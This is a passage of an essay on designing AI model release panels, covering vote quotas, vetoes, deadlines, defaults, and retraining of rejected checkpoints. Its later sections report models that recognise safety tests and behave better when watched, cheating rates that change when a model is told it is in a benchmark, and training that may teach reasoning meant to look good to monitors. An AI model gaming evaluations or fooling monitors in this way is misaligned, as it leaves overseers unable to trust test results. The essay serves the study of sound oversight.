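One honest reviewer is enough to produce that second result. In the release example, suppose four of the five reviewers vote strategically and the fifth always votes honestly. The panel then releases only 0.5 per cent of unsafe candidates, slightly fewer than under 4 of 5, but it rejects 58 per cent of safe ones. A veto therefore leads to more false releases only if every reviewer is strategic, but it leads to more false rejections either way. For a lab, the more dependable objection to unanimity is that it rejects too many safe models.

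Most labs probably collect sign-offs one after another instead of all at once. In theory this should not affect the votes, because even without seeing earlier votes, a reviewer can reason as if their own will decide the outcome. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared the two procedures under both unanimity and majority rule and found that people behaved quite differently between them. Evidence from simultaneous votes may therefore be a poor guide to panels whose later members can see earlier sign-offs.

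### An ordinary refusal and a veto

*A rationale for unanimity in committees*, by Breitmoser and Valasek, notes that committees often use unanimity even though earlier studies found it poor at combining information. One possible compromise is majority rule with veto power, which lets a member vote no without blocking the proposal, or veto it. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, found that this rule did better than unanimity in laboratory tests, as theory predicts.

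If a release requires 5 of 5 sign-offs, a reviewer can report mildly unfavourable evidence only by stopping the release. If reviewers can instead record an ordinary refusal, the panel can count it against the approvals and keep the veto for findings so serious that no number of approvals should outweigh them. The formula does not account for such findings because it assumes that all evidence is equally strong.

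A lab that tries this should explain the options carefully. Bouton and colleagues found that some people vote strategically while others follow their information, and that how the experimenters presented the veto strongly affected the results. If the form presents a veto as the normal way to disagree, reviewers may use it that way, and the rule will work much like unanimity.

### Who can end the testing

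Reviewers can often keep testing instead of approving or refusing a checkpoint. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) models a group that watches the same evidence accumulate and votes on when to stop, where testing burdens each member for as long as it continues. The lab can set the number of votes required to stop testing separately from the number required to release.

Making it easier to stop testing generally reduces learning, and if any one member can end the testing, the group learns too little. Requiring everyone to agree to stop can lead to too much testing. But as in committee search, sharing control makes waiting less valuable, so members tend to stop earlier than they would alone. Zhou finds that a group that must agree unanimously tests for longer than every member would alone only if its members fail to coordinate. Disagreement among members makes the inefficiency worse under either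 rule.

Requiring many sign-offs therefore gives less protection if one impatient person can cut the testing short. Suppose the product lead ends testing early and each reviewer's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent. If the reviewers still vote honestly, a panel that requires 4 of 5 sign-offs will release 3.1 per cent of unsafe candidates instead of 0.7 per cent.

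## Set the deadline and the outcome if it passes

A panel's deadline might be a launch date, the end of a contract or the month when the training budget runs out. As it approaches, reviewers accept worse candidates. How much worse depends on how many candidates are still to come and on what happens if the panel hasn't chosen one by the deadline.

### Work backwards from the last candidate

Economists solve such problems by backward induction. They work out the last decision first, use its value as the value of waiting at the decision before it, and continue back to the start. Suppose three candidates remain, their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and delay carries no penalty. If all three fail, the lab releases nothing, which is worth 0.

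A CEO who decides alone should accept the last candidate whatever its quality, since any value beats 0. The last candidate is worth 0.5 on average, so the CEO should release the second only if it is worth at least 0.5. Before seeing the second candidate, the CEO can expect 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, and so should release the first only if it is worth at least that much. The CEO reaches the last candidate if the first is worth less than 0.625 and the second less than 0.5, which happens 31 per cent of the time.

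Now suppose that three reviewers with independent priorities must all approve. They also accept any final candidate and require at least 0.5 from the second. All three approve the second candidate only 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who rejects the first candidate can expect 0.125 × 0.75 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.531. Each reviewer therefore requires at least 0.531 from the first candidate, and all three approve it about 10 per cent of the time. The panel reaches the last candidate 0.897 × 0.875 = 78 per cent of the time.

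| Who decides | Standard for the first | For the second | For the last | Chance of reaching the last | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 31% | 0.70 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.531 | 0.5 | 0 | 78% | 0.56 |

The unanimous panel has the lowest standard for the first candidate but is still by far the most likely to run out of candidates. Suppose the first candidate is worth 0.9 to the misuse and alignment leads but 0.5 to the product lead, who vetoes it. The second is worth 0.7 to the misuse lead, 0.8 to the product lead and 0.4 to the alignment lead, who vetoes it. The last is worth 0.3 to two of the leads and 0.2 to the third, and everyone approves it because otherwise the lab would release nothing.

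The panel has avoided deadlock by approving a candidate that all three reviewers like less than either of the two they rejected. Each veto made sense at the time, because the reviewer could expect a better result from waiting. But the record shows three approvals, just as it would for an excellent model, so a lab should also record how many candidates were still to come when the panel voted. If the lab has kept the first checkpoint, it would do better to release that one.

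Starting earlier does little to help a unanimous panel. With twelve candidates instead of three, such a panel still reaches the last one 45 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the CEO and 2 per cent for a 2-of-3 panel.

*Multi-Agent Search with Deadline* (Kamada and Muto, 2011) studies searches in continuous time that require everyone to agree. In its example, a couple must agree on an apartment before their lease ends. Apartments come up at random moments, and the couple's standards fall as the date approaches. The paper shows that the search takes up a substantial share of the available time even if new options arrive extremely often. If values are independent and uniformly distributed, one person uses a third of the time on average and two people use half. The same formula gives three fifths for three people.

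They give two reasons why adding people lengthens the search. Each member expects the others to become less demanding later, which is a reason to hold out now. If tastes differ, the options the others will accept later also include some that this member especially likes. So a lab that produces checkpoints faster should not expect a unanimous panel to finish much sooner. This result assumes nobody benefits from an agreement until the deadline. If benefits start at once and members discount the future, they agree almost immediately when options arrive very frequently.

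Panels can also get stuck in a way this calculation leaves out. If every reviewer is sure a colleague will refuse, no single approval can change the result, so they may as well all refuse everything. Kamada and Muto exclude this outcome by assuming a small chance that any member approves by mistake. The chair of a real panel could ask each reviewer, "Would you approve if the others did?"

### Release or no release by default

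In the example so far, any release was better than none. If values instead run from −1 to 1, half of all candidates do more harm than good. If the deadline forces a release, a CEO who has rejected the first two candidates must release the third, even if it is harmful. The CEO accepts the first candidate only if its value is at least 0.25 and the second only if its value is at least 0, and reaches the third 31 per cent of the time, as before. Half of those third candidates are harmful, so a CEO who decides alone and knows every candidate's value exactly still releases a harmful one about 16 per cent of the time.

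If the default is no release, the CEO never releases a harmful candidate. The standards rise to 0.39, 0.25 and 0, and the lab releases nothing 22 per cent of the time. The next table adds the panels, counting a candidate as harmful if the average of the three reviewers' values is below 0.

| Who decides | Default | Nothing released | Harmful candidate released | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
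| One person | Release | 0% | 16% | 0.39 |
| One person | No release | 22% | 0% | 0.48 |
| 2 of 3 | Release | 0% | 21% | 0.20 |
| 2 of 3 | No release | 19% | 5.5% | 0.24 |
| 3 of 3 | Release | 0% | 39% | 0.11 |
| 3 of 3 | No release | 72% | 0% | 0.15 |

Releasing nothing is the better default in all three cases. The worst combination for safety is a veto for every reviewer and a forced release at the deadline, because reviewers can reject the good candidates and then cannot block the last one. A lab that gives every reviewer a veto and treats the launch date as fixed has this combination, whatever its written policy.

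Keeping rejected checkpoints reduces the danger a little. If the CEO can choose the best of the three checkpoints at the deadline, a forced release is harmful only if all three are harmful, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time.

The argument for no release holds only if the old model is safe to keep. If attackers have found a way around its safeguards and the candidate fixes the problem, keeping the old model may be more dangerous than releasing the candidate. A lab could set a separate default for such fixes, which might include switching off the old model.

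### Who gains from each default

The default also gives some reviewers more power than others. Suppose the product lead and the misuse lead each have a veto, three candidates remain, and values again run from 0 to 1. If both value releasing nothing at 0, each expects 0.60. But if the misuse lead is content with the old model and values releasing nothing at 0.5, they will refuse the last candidate half the time. Knowing this, the product lead will accept the first candidate if its value to them is at least 0.36, while the misuse lead requires 0.68.

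The lab now releases a checkpoint 72 per cent of the time. When it does, the checkpoint is worth 0.80 on average to the misuse lead and 0.59 to the product lead. The two have equal formal powers, but the misuse lead loses less if nothing is released, so the product lead has to make most of the concessions.

If the default is release, their positions reverse, and a product lead who likes the current candidate can reject every proposed safeguard and wait for the deadline. The default also affects people outside the panel. A default of no release hurts users who need the new model and benefits people it might harm. Neither group has a vote, so a lab should not choose the default for its reviewers' convenience.

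Power can also shift as time passes. Kamada and Muto describe two members who discount the future and face options that mostly suit one of them better. Far from the deadline, both expect to do about equally well. As it approaches, they are more likely to settle for an ordinary option, so the favoured member gains and the other loses. Very close to the deadline, the favoured member also starts to fear ending with nothing and becomes less demanding.

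### Voting again until time runs out

A panel may have to choose one of several stored checkpoints by a fixed date, voting repeatedly until enough reviewers agree. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of choice. Everyone first votes for a favourite. In each later round, those who want to switch say so, and the system picks one of them at random to change their vote. An option can still win if it needs no more extra votes than there are rounds left. If no option gets the required number of votes by the deadline, the group gets the default, which everyone likes least.

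Bannikova and colleagues prove that if at least one option can win at the start, rational voters never end with the default. As options drop out, voters move to the best one that remains. In simulations that required unanimity, 10 voters needed 6 to 8 rounds to guarantee agreement, depending on the data, and 30 voters needed 19 to 25. Voters who switched whenever it would strengthen their best available option changed their votes more often than those who switched only when they had to, but they needed the same number of rounds.

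When ten voters had six rounds or fewer and managed to agree, they always chose an option that had led at the start. With more time, less popular options sometimes won, although even the least popular winner began, on average, no more than one vote behind the leader. A chair who wants the early favourite to win therefore has a reason to set a short deadline, but the voters may then fail to agree.

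People did worse than the theory predicts. In a user study, 72 students played 264 games in groups of eight. They earned credit towards their course grade according to how much they liked the winning option, and nothing if the group failed to agree. All-student groups agreed in 105 of 120 games. When two of the eight players were bots, 137 of 144 games ended in agreement, as did all 1,250 games played only by bots.

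Some students made the mistake of switching to an option they liked less than a more popular one. But even without such mistakes, 11 per cent of the student-only games failed. Bannikova and colleagues suggest that some students refused to switch when the group needed them to. So a group can deadlock even when every member prefers any agreement to none.

They also suggest letting bots vote on people's behalf. That could be sensible for choosing a restaurant, but a lab wants a named person to be responsible for a safety sign-off. Their model assumes everybody likes the default least. But a reviewer who thinks every stored checkpoint is unsafe should hold out, and in that case a rule that makes agreement easier would make the outcome worse.

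### How long the deadline should be

The best length for the deadline depends on what the delay is for. Suppose the product lead and the misuse lead each propose a release plan. Each knows whether their own plan is good or mediocre for everyone but cannot prove it, and each gets a private benefit if the lab adopts their plan. At most one plan is good. Both leads would prefer a plan they knew to be good, but if neither plan is good, each wants their own. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) study this situation in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, with a coin flip to choose the plan if neither side gives in by the deadline.

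A lead with a good plan never gives in. A lead with a mediocre plan gives in at random, at a rate that rises over time, because the longer the other lead holds out, the more likely their plan is to be good. Because delay is harmful, holding out is evidence of a good plan in a way that talk is not. Concessions stop near the deadline, when there is little time left to wait. Damiano and colleagues call this stalling if a lead with a mediocre plan still gives in at the last moment, and deadlock if that lead holds out to the end.

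Let h be the difference in value between a good and a mediocre plan, b the private benefit and c the cost of delay per week. Let g be the chance, as a lead with a mediocre plan sees it at the start, that the other plan is mediocre too. If g is below g* = 1 − b/h, the leads should decide at once, because a lead with a mediocre plan will give in immediately. They should also decide at once if g is close to 1, since waiting would rarely uncover a good plan. In between, the best deadline is

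(b/c) × [g*/2 + ln((1 − g*)/(1 − g))]

With h = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.05 and g = 0.6, g* is 0.5 and the best deadline is 4.7 weeks. For the first 2.2 weeks, a lead with a mediocre plan may give in at any time. No lead gives in during the next 2.5 weeks, until the last day, when any lead with a mediocre plan does.

A deadline of one week would be worse than none, because neither lead would give in and they would flip the coin a week later. With two weeks, there would be some early concessions and then deadlock, so an extension would help. Extending the deadline beyond 4.7 weeks only adds delay. Extensions are hard to judge in practice because stalling and deadlock look the same from outside until the last day.

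No lab should settle a safety question by coin toss. Damiano and colleagues note that a missed deadline may in practice lead to binding arbitration, which their model leaves out, and they get similar results if both sides face a penalty for failing to agree. A deadline that is equally likely to arrive at any moment doesn't work, because there is no last day on which to give in. The leads must also believe the deadline will hold, because once the quiet period starts, both would rather settle immediately. If they expect to do so, they will behave differently from the beginning.

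A lab can also impose a delay after each split vote. In *Optimal delay in committees*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2021) find that when a committee can credibly impose only a limited delay, the best scheme sometimes imposes less than the maximum. Under that scheme, members alternate between conceding as much as they can and conceding nothing. A standard two-week pause after every disagreement is therefore probably not the best rule.

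Deadlines affect the work as well as the vote. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies partners who contribute to a shared project and know privately whether their own efforts have succeeded. When the deadline is far away, unsuccessful partners rely on the others' efforts. When it is close, successful partners hide their success to keep the others working. If reviewers divide up the tests, a lab could reduce both problems by setting a date for each set of results before the final deadline.

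### A required lead that shrinks with time

Some voting rules become easier to satisfy as time passes. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) ask when an organisation should stop collecting votes on a single proposal. Votes arrive gradually, each day of delay does some harm, and the aim is to choose what the majority of all eligible voters wants. The best rule is to stop once one side leads by enough. The required lead depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left, and it falls to zero at the deadline, when the leading side wins.

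One of their examples could describe a release panel. Suppose three of seven reviewers have approved, one has refused and three have yet to vote. If every possible split of the seven votes was equally likely beforehand, the chance that a majority favours release is 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Whether that is enough to stop voting depends on when the remaining votes are expected. In the example, few votes are expected at first and most on the last of three days. A lead of two votes is enough to stop on the first day but not on the second, because waiting one more day will probably bring in all the missing votes. The required lead falls steadily only if votes don't start arriving faster later on.

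Bhatt and colleagues tested a simplified version on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on spending and software changes. Under Polkadot's existing rule, a proposal passes once its share of support and its turnout both meet thresholds that fall over 28 days, to a simple majority and no minimum turnout. A proposal that hasn't passed by then is rejected. The researchers set their own rule using the older half of the votes, then tested it by replaying the newer half, 466 in all. With an error tolerance of 2 per cent, the typical decision came 15 days earlier than under the existing rule. The new rule's decisions differed from the final majority of voting accounts in 1.7 per cent of cases.

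The test compares early decisions with later majorities, so it doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Like Condorcet's result, the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Its threshold falls because few votes are still missing. If all seven reviewers have voted, there is nothing left to predict, so the result doesn't justify a lab replacing unanimity with a majority because a launch date is near.

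### Four ways out of a deadlock

A lab whose panel cannot agree could extend the deadline, pass the decision to someone senior, release the model to fewer people or lower the quota. The table shows the result of each remedy for the unanimous panel with three candidates, values from −1 to 1 and no release by default, assuming reviewers know about the remedy from the start.

| Rule | Nothing released | Harmful candidate released | Expected value |
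|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 throughout | 72% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Extension: one more candidate | 66% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Escalation: the CEO decides on the last candidate | 42% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Limited release of the last candidate | 56% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Falling quota: 2 of 3 for the last candidate | 42% | 5.3% | 0.19 |
| 2 of 3 throughout | 19% | 5.5% | 0.24 |

An extension adds no harmful releases here, but it barely reduces the chance of ending with nothing, and it becomes dangerous when reviewers merely hope for it. Suppose again that candidates are worth 0 to 1, and that at the last scheduled vote each reviewer sees a 50 per cent chance of one more candidate. Each reviewer's standard for approval then rises from 0 to 0.25, and all three approve the candidate only 42 per cent of the time. If the extension comes half the time, 29 per cent of panels that reach this vote end with nothing, though every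 reviewer would have preferred any of the candidates to nothing. A lab should state in advance what justifies an extension, such as an unfinished test that could change a reviewer's vote.

The escalation row assumes that the CEO shares the product lead's priorities, so the product lead has little reason to compromise and 83 per cent of searches end up with the CEO. The product lead expects 0.31 and each of the other two only 0.09, so their vetoes are worth very little. Escalation is safer if the senior person has no stake in the launch, or can only strengthen the terms of release, not override a refusal. If the senior person can also end the testing, the panel will probably learn less, as in Zhou's model.

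The calculation assumes that a limited release halves the benefit or harm to each reviewer and adds 0.2 for what the lab learns from a small group of users. A reviewer can then accept a mildly harmful candidate they would have vetoed for general release, though all three must still approve the restricted version. But a limited release may grow into a general one without another vote. To prevent this, permission could expire on a fixed date unless the panel renews it, but that protection is useless for published weights.

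Lowering the quota for the last vote gives reviewers a reason to wait for it. In the example, each reviewer's standard for the second candidate rises from 0.06 to 0.13, and the chance that all three approve it falls from 10 to 8 per cent. Bhatt and colleagues warn that in large votes, a minority too small to win early may similarly wait for the threshold to fall. Compared with requiring two of three approvals throughout, the panel releases harmful candidates almost as often and is more than twice as likely to release nothing. If a lab would accept two approvals at the deadline because its reviewers have different priorities, it should usually accept two from the start.

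A falling quota is easier to justify when reviewers share a goal and disagree only about the evidence, as on the five-person panel that required four approvals in every vote except the final one, which required three. Even then, the lab should fix the schedule before testing begins. Otherwise, people who want a particular candidate released can argue that the vote on it is the final one, so the lower quota applies.

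## Decide how to treat checkpoints that fail and come back

After the panel refuses a candidate, a lab can train a new one or change the old one and resubmit it. OpenAI could do either even after deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The error rates calculated so far apply to a single candidate. Repeated attempts raise the chance that an unsafe one gets through, and can also make the tests less informative.

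### How false releases add up

If five reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and at least four must approve a candidate, an unsafe one passes only 0.7 per cent of the time. But if the lab submits ten unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)¹⁰, or 6.5 per cent.

This assumes that the reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that the tests they all rely on miss the danger in 5 per cent of unsafe candidates, and that every reviewer then approves. If this can happen independently for each candidate, at least one of the ten passes 44 per cent of the time. The next table compares what the lab gains by requiring more signatures with what it gains by improving the tests.

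| Rule | One unsafe candidate passes | At least one of ten passes | Safe candidates refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 5.6% | 44% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 5.0% | 40% | 67% |
| 10 of 10 | 5.0% | 40% | 89% |
| 4 of 5, with half as many shared failures | 3.2% | 27% | 26% |

Extra signatures protect only against errors that reviewers make separately, and a panel of five has already removed most of those.

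Successive checkpoints may also share faults, so a test that misses the danger in one may miss it in all of them. If the 5 per cent is the chance of such a lasting blind spot, the chance of at least one false release in ten candidates is only 11 per cent. But when the blind spot exists, the first unsafe candidate passes, and the lab never sees the run of rejections that might have warned it.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) tested repeated voting on the answers of a chatbot that had to keep a password secret from a customer trying to trick it. Six checkers, also language models, voted on each answer, and the chatbot wrote a new one whenever four or more disapproved. In an earlier sample of unchecked answers, 22 per cent revealed something about the password, compared with 3.2 per cent of 1,000 answers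 that the checkers approved.

Watts and Sokol made two predictions. The first, which treated all bad answers as equally easy to spot, gave 2.2 per cent, and the second, which assumed that some are harder to spot than others, gave 4.2 per cent. The predictions differ much more on the cost of further safety. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth adds 3.5 times the cost of an unchecked answer under the first and 13.4 times under the second. The second figure is higher because the bad answers that survive many votes are mostly those that every checker misses. The same should hold for checkpoints, although replacing a rejected checkpoint costs a lab far more than replacing a rejected answer.

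### Fresh candidates until one passes

The ten candidates in the example were all unsafe. Usually some are safe, and the lab cares about how many of the models it releases are unsafe. If it discards every refused candidate and trains a new one independently, approval of the eighth candidate is as good evidence of safety as the same approval of the first. The risk then depends on how common safe candidates are. The next table is for reviewers who err independently, except in the last column.

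| Share of candidates that are safe | Average candidates until release | Released models that are unsafe | The same, if shared tests miss 5% of unsafe candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 12.5 | 7.6% | 41% |
| 1% | 71 | 47% | 88% |

A lab doesn't know which row it is in, but its rejections are evidence. Suppose it thinks its training method is equally likely to produce safe candidates 80 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. If the first candidate passes, there is a 1.1 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If three fail and the fourth passes, the chance is 4.7 per cent, and if five fail and the sixth passes, it is 6.7 per cent. The test is equally accurate each time, but each failure makes the 10 per cent rate more likely. If a false release is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the quota formula gives four approvals for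 the first two candidates and five for the third.

### Training a rejected candidate until it passes

The calculation changes if the lab trains a model to pass. MacDermott (2025) explains why with an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Nine out of ten of a lab's training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones.

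If the lab tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, because the odds start at 1 to 9 and a pass multiplies them by nine. But if the lab rewards the model during training for passing the test, the chance is probably only about 10 per cent. This example assumes that a misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass. Training will tend to find that change, so nearly every model will pass and a pass will barely change the odds that a model is aligned.

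MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The method works until somebody puts up a poster with the sentence and the size of the prize for translating it, because people then look up the translation.

The post responded to the view that a lab whose detector finds misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. MacDermott's third option, discarding the model and starting again, needs a decent test and a fair number of good ideas. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2 per cent. Several independent detectors would help, a point made in the post's discussion. In the original example, passing two independent tests of the same quality would raise the chance of alignment to 90 per cent.

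Commenters also objected that a lab's ideas are not independent, since alignment may turn out to be easy, in which case most of them work, or hard, in which case none do. Discarding failures helps only between these extremes. Real developers also use earlier scores to choose their next attempt, rather than picking ideas at random, so some information about the test leaks into the model. MacDermott accepts this but thinks it does much less damage than training on the test directly.

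A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither approach always wins. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

(odds before the test) × (share of aligned models that pass) / (share of misaligned models that pass)

Training on the test lowers the last ratio but may raise the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test, for instance by instilling good values while the model is still too weak to fake them. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent and cuts the ratio from nine to two. A model that passes then has a 75 per cent chance of being aligned, compared with 50 per cent from discarding failures. If the share rises only to 20 per cent, the chance is 33 per cent, which is worse than discarding failures.

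The reply also points out that a lab may be able to afford to throw away only a few expensive training runs. It recommends using good tests on trial runs to learn which training ideas to abandon. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) similarly argues that training against an imperfect measure can help produce the behaviour developers want. That paper is about monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

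This dispute is mostly about how to make a good model, and the critics may be right about that. A release panel only has to find out whether a model is good, which requires a test the lab did not train on. Labs can also spoil a test by accident. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

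Suppose our five reviewers have refused an unsafe candidate and the lab retrains it. Half the time, retraining removes the fault. A quarter of the time, the model only learns to pass the shared tests, and reviewers approve it as often as they would a safe one. In the remaining quarter, the fault is still there and visible. Of the retrained candidates that pass, 34 per cent are unsafe with a quota of four and 33 per cent with a quota of five.

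### Models that recognise tests

A test can also lose its value because the model can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites studies showing that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often knew what they were for. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

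The most worrying evidence about resubmission is that training itself seems to increase models' awareness of being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this awareness rose during reinforcement learning at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At OpenAI, it rose even after training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. A candidate that comes back after more safety training may therefore be better at recognizing the tests.

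Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look much safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one kind of task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

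Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 that found the opposite pattern. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they correctly identified the test's purpose, but in only 23 per cent when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the results suggest that a panel can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every good score.

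A developer also cannot rely on models to reveal that they have noticed a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will miss cases where the model recognises a test and acts on that without saying so. Anthropic's Risk Report concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than the company can measure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

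Researchers have partial remedies for models recognising tests. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, got a model to behave as it would in deployment by altering its internal activity to suppress that recognition. When Anthropic tried something similar, the model's behaviour became moderately more misaligned, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, so the ordinary test had been somewhat too favourable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models can identify a particular test.

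If the model recognises a test, the result can mislead all five reviewers at once, making it a shared failure of the kind in the first table. Before voting, a panel should assess how easily the model could detect each test and give less weight to the ones it probably detected. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends stronger safeguards after release, which makes sense if no test before release can settle whether a checkpoint is safe.

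### What drug approval can teach

Drug companies have long resubmitted rejected products to regulators. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result as it arrives, and the applicant can give up at any time. The outcome depends on what each side can insist on.

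In the first version, the applicant may ask for approval only once, and the regulator's decision is final. The regulator will approve if that is even slightly better than refusing, so the applicant stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough. Suppose, as before, that releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −10 and 80 per cent of candidates are safe. The panel should then approve a candidate once the probability that it is safe reaches 10/11, or 91 per cent. If testing is instant and free, every safe candidate eventually reaches that point, and so do 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. The panel's average gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0, which is no better than if it had refused every candidate.

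If the applicant may return, the regulator can wait for more evidence before approving. This tougher standard leads to fewer false approvals, but applicants give up sooner, so more good products never reach the market. In the third version, the regulator commits to a standard before research starts. It sets that standard lower than the one it would insist on later, to keep applicants from giving up, and both sides do better than when applicants may return but no standard is fixed.

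The three versions roughly follow the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies decided when to market a drug and doctors judged it on the evidence available. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask for more evidence. Amendments in 1962 let it set standards in advance.

In this model, allowing only one submission is the most lenient rule a lab can adopt, though it may seem strict, unless the lab also fixes the standard beforehand. Henry and Ottaviani find that allowing a single submission can be best for society when research is expensive, because it avoids delay and abandoned products. But they count the applicant's profit as a benefit and assume that the regulator's losses include all the harm, so their result would be a poor guide for a panel that ignored harm to people outside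 the company.

They also describe work by McClellan, who let the approval standard depend on earlier results. The best rule then lowers the standard after bad news, but never so far that approval does more harm than good. McClellan's regulator does this to keep a discouraged applicant from quitting. A lab that has already spent heavily on a model may need little encouragement, so this result may not conflict with asking for more sign-offs when a candidate returns.

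The standard in these models is also a probability of safety rather than a number of votes. A refusal lowers the starting odds, so it takes more approvals to reach the same probability. McClellan finds that when the applicant knows more than the regulator, as a training team often does, the best rule gives confident applicants an easier standard at first but penalises them if the public results are bad.

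The FDA's rules don't state a limit on attempts. Under the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the agency's rejection letter describes all the specific deficiencies it has found, and a resubmission must address every one. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn. It may also refuse an application that leaves out a relevant study without explaining why. The FDA's *Classifying Resubmissions of Original NDAs, BLAs, and Efficacy Supplements* (2024) gives reviewers two months for minor resubmissions and six for major ones, starting only after the company has addressed every deficiency.

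The FDA eventually approves many of the drugs it first rejects. Of 21 new drugs it turned down in 2023, it had approved 11 by the end of 2024, according to Citeline. But success seems to become rare after several attempts. RAPS's *Study shows impact of complete response letters* cites a 2012 industry analysis in which only 1.4 per cent of submissions after the third round won approval.

A rejected checkpoint usually comes back as a different model, perhaps one that the lab trained on the complaint that led to the rejection. That training may have taught the model to behave well only in the safety tests. A rejected drug can't adapt to its trials this way, and it often comes back as the same molecule with better data, so labs need protections that drug regulators don't.

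### Rules for a second attempt

For a retrained candidate, the most useful protection is probably a held-out test that the training team has never seen. Suppose that, among the candidates that got past the panel in the retraining example, such a test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe ones and passes 90 per cent of the safe ones. The share of unsafe models among those that pass both the panel and the test is then 10 per cent, down from 34 per cent with the panel alone. Requiring a fifth signature reduced it only to 33 per cent.

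Once engineers know exactly what a model got wrong on a held-out test, they can train on it, and the panel needs a new test. This is a reason not to copy the FDA's full list of deficiencies too literally. The panel should describe the dangerous behaviour clearly enough for engineers to look for its cause, but keep the test questions to itself.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated attacks that had broken earlier safeguards and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Repeating old attacks tests whether the lab has fixed the known problems, and running new ones tests whether the fixes also work against other attacks.

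A limit on attempts works best as a signal to re-examine the training method. Suppose the lab must do this after three refusals in a row, before it submits anything else. If every candidate is unsafe, the chance of a false release before that point is 2 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent over ten candidates. With the shared test failures, it is 16 per cent instead of 44. The rule would rarely interrupt a good method. If 80 per cent of candidates are safe, the first three are all refused only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent of the time if 10 per cent are safe.

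Retraining should have a limit too. According to a Redwood Research post written with Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, researchers already limit the number of reinforcement learning steps because a model trained for too long against one imperfect measure learns to exploit that measure's flaws.

Neither limit is much use unless the lab records every failure. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) condemns "testing into compliance", in which a manufacturer repeats a test until a drug passes and ignores the earlier results. The manufacturer must set the maximum number of retests in advance and report all of them. It also can't use an average to hide a failure. If a drug must contain 90 to 110 per cent of the stated dose and three tests give 89, 90 and 91, the average is acceptable, but the two later results tend to confirm the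 failure.

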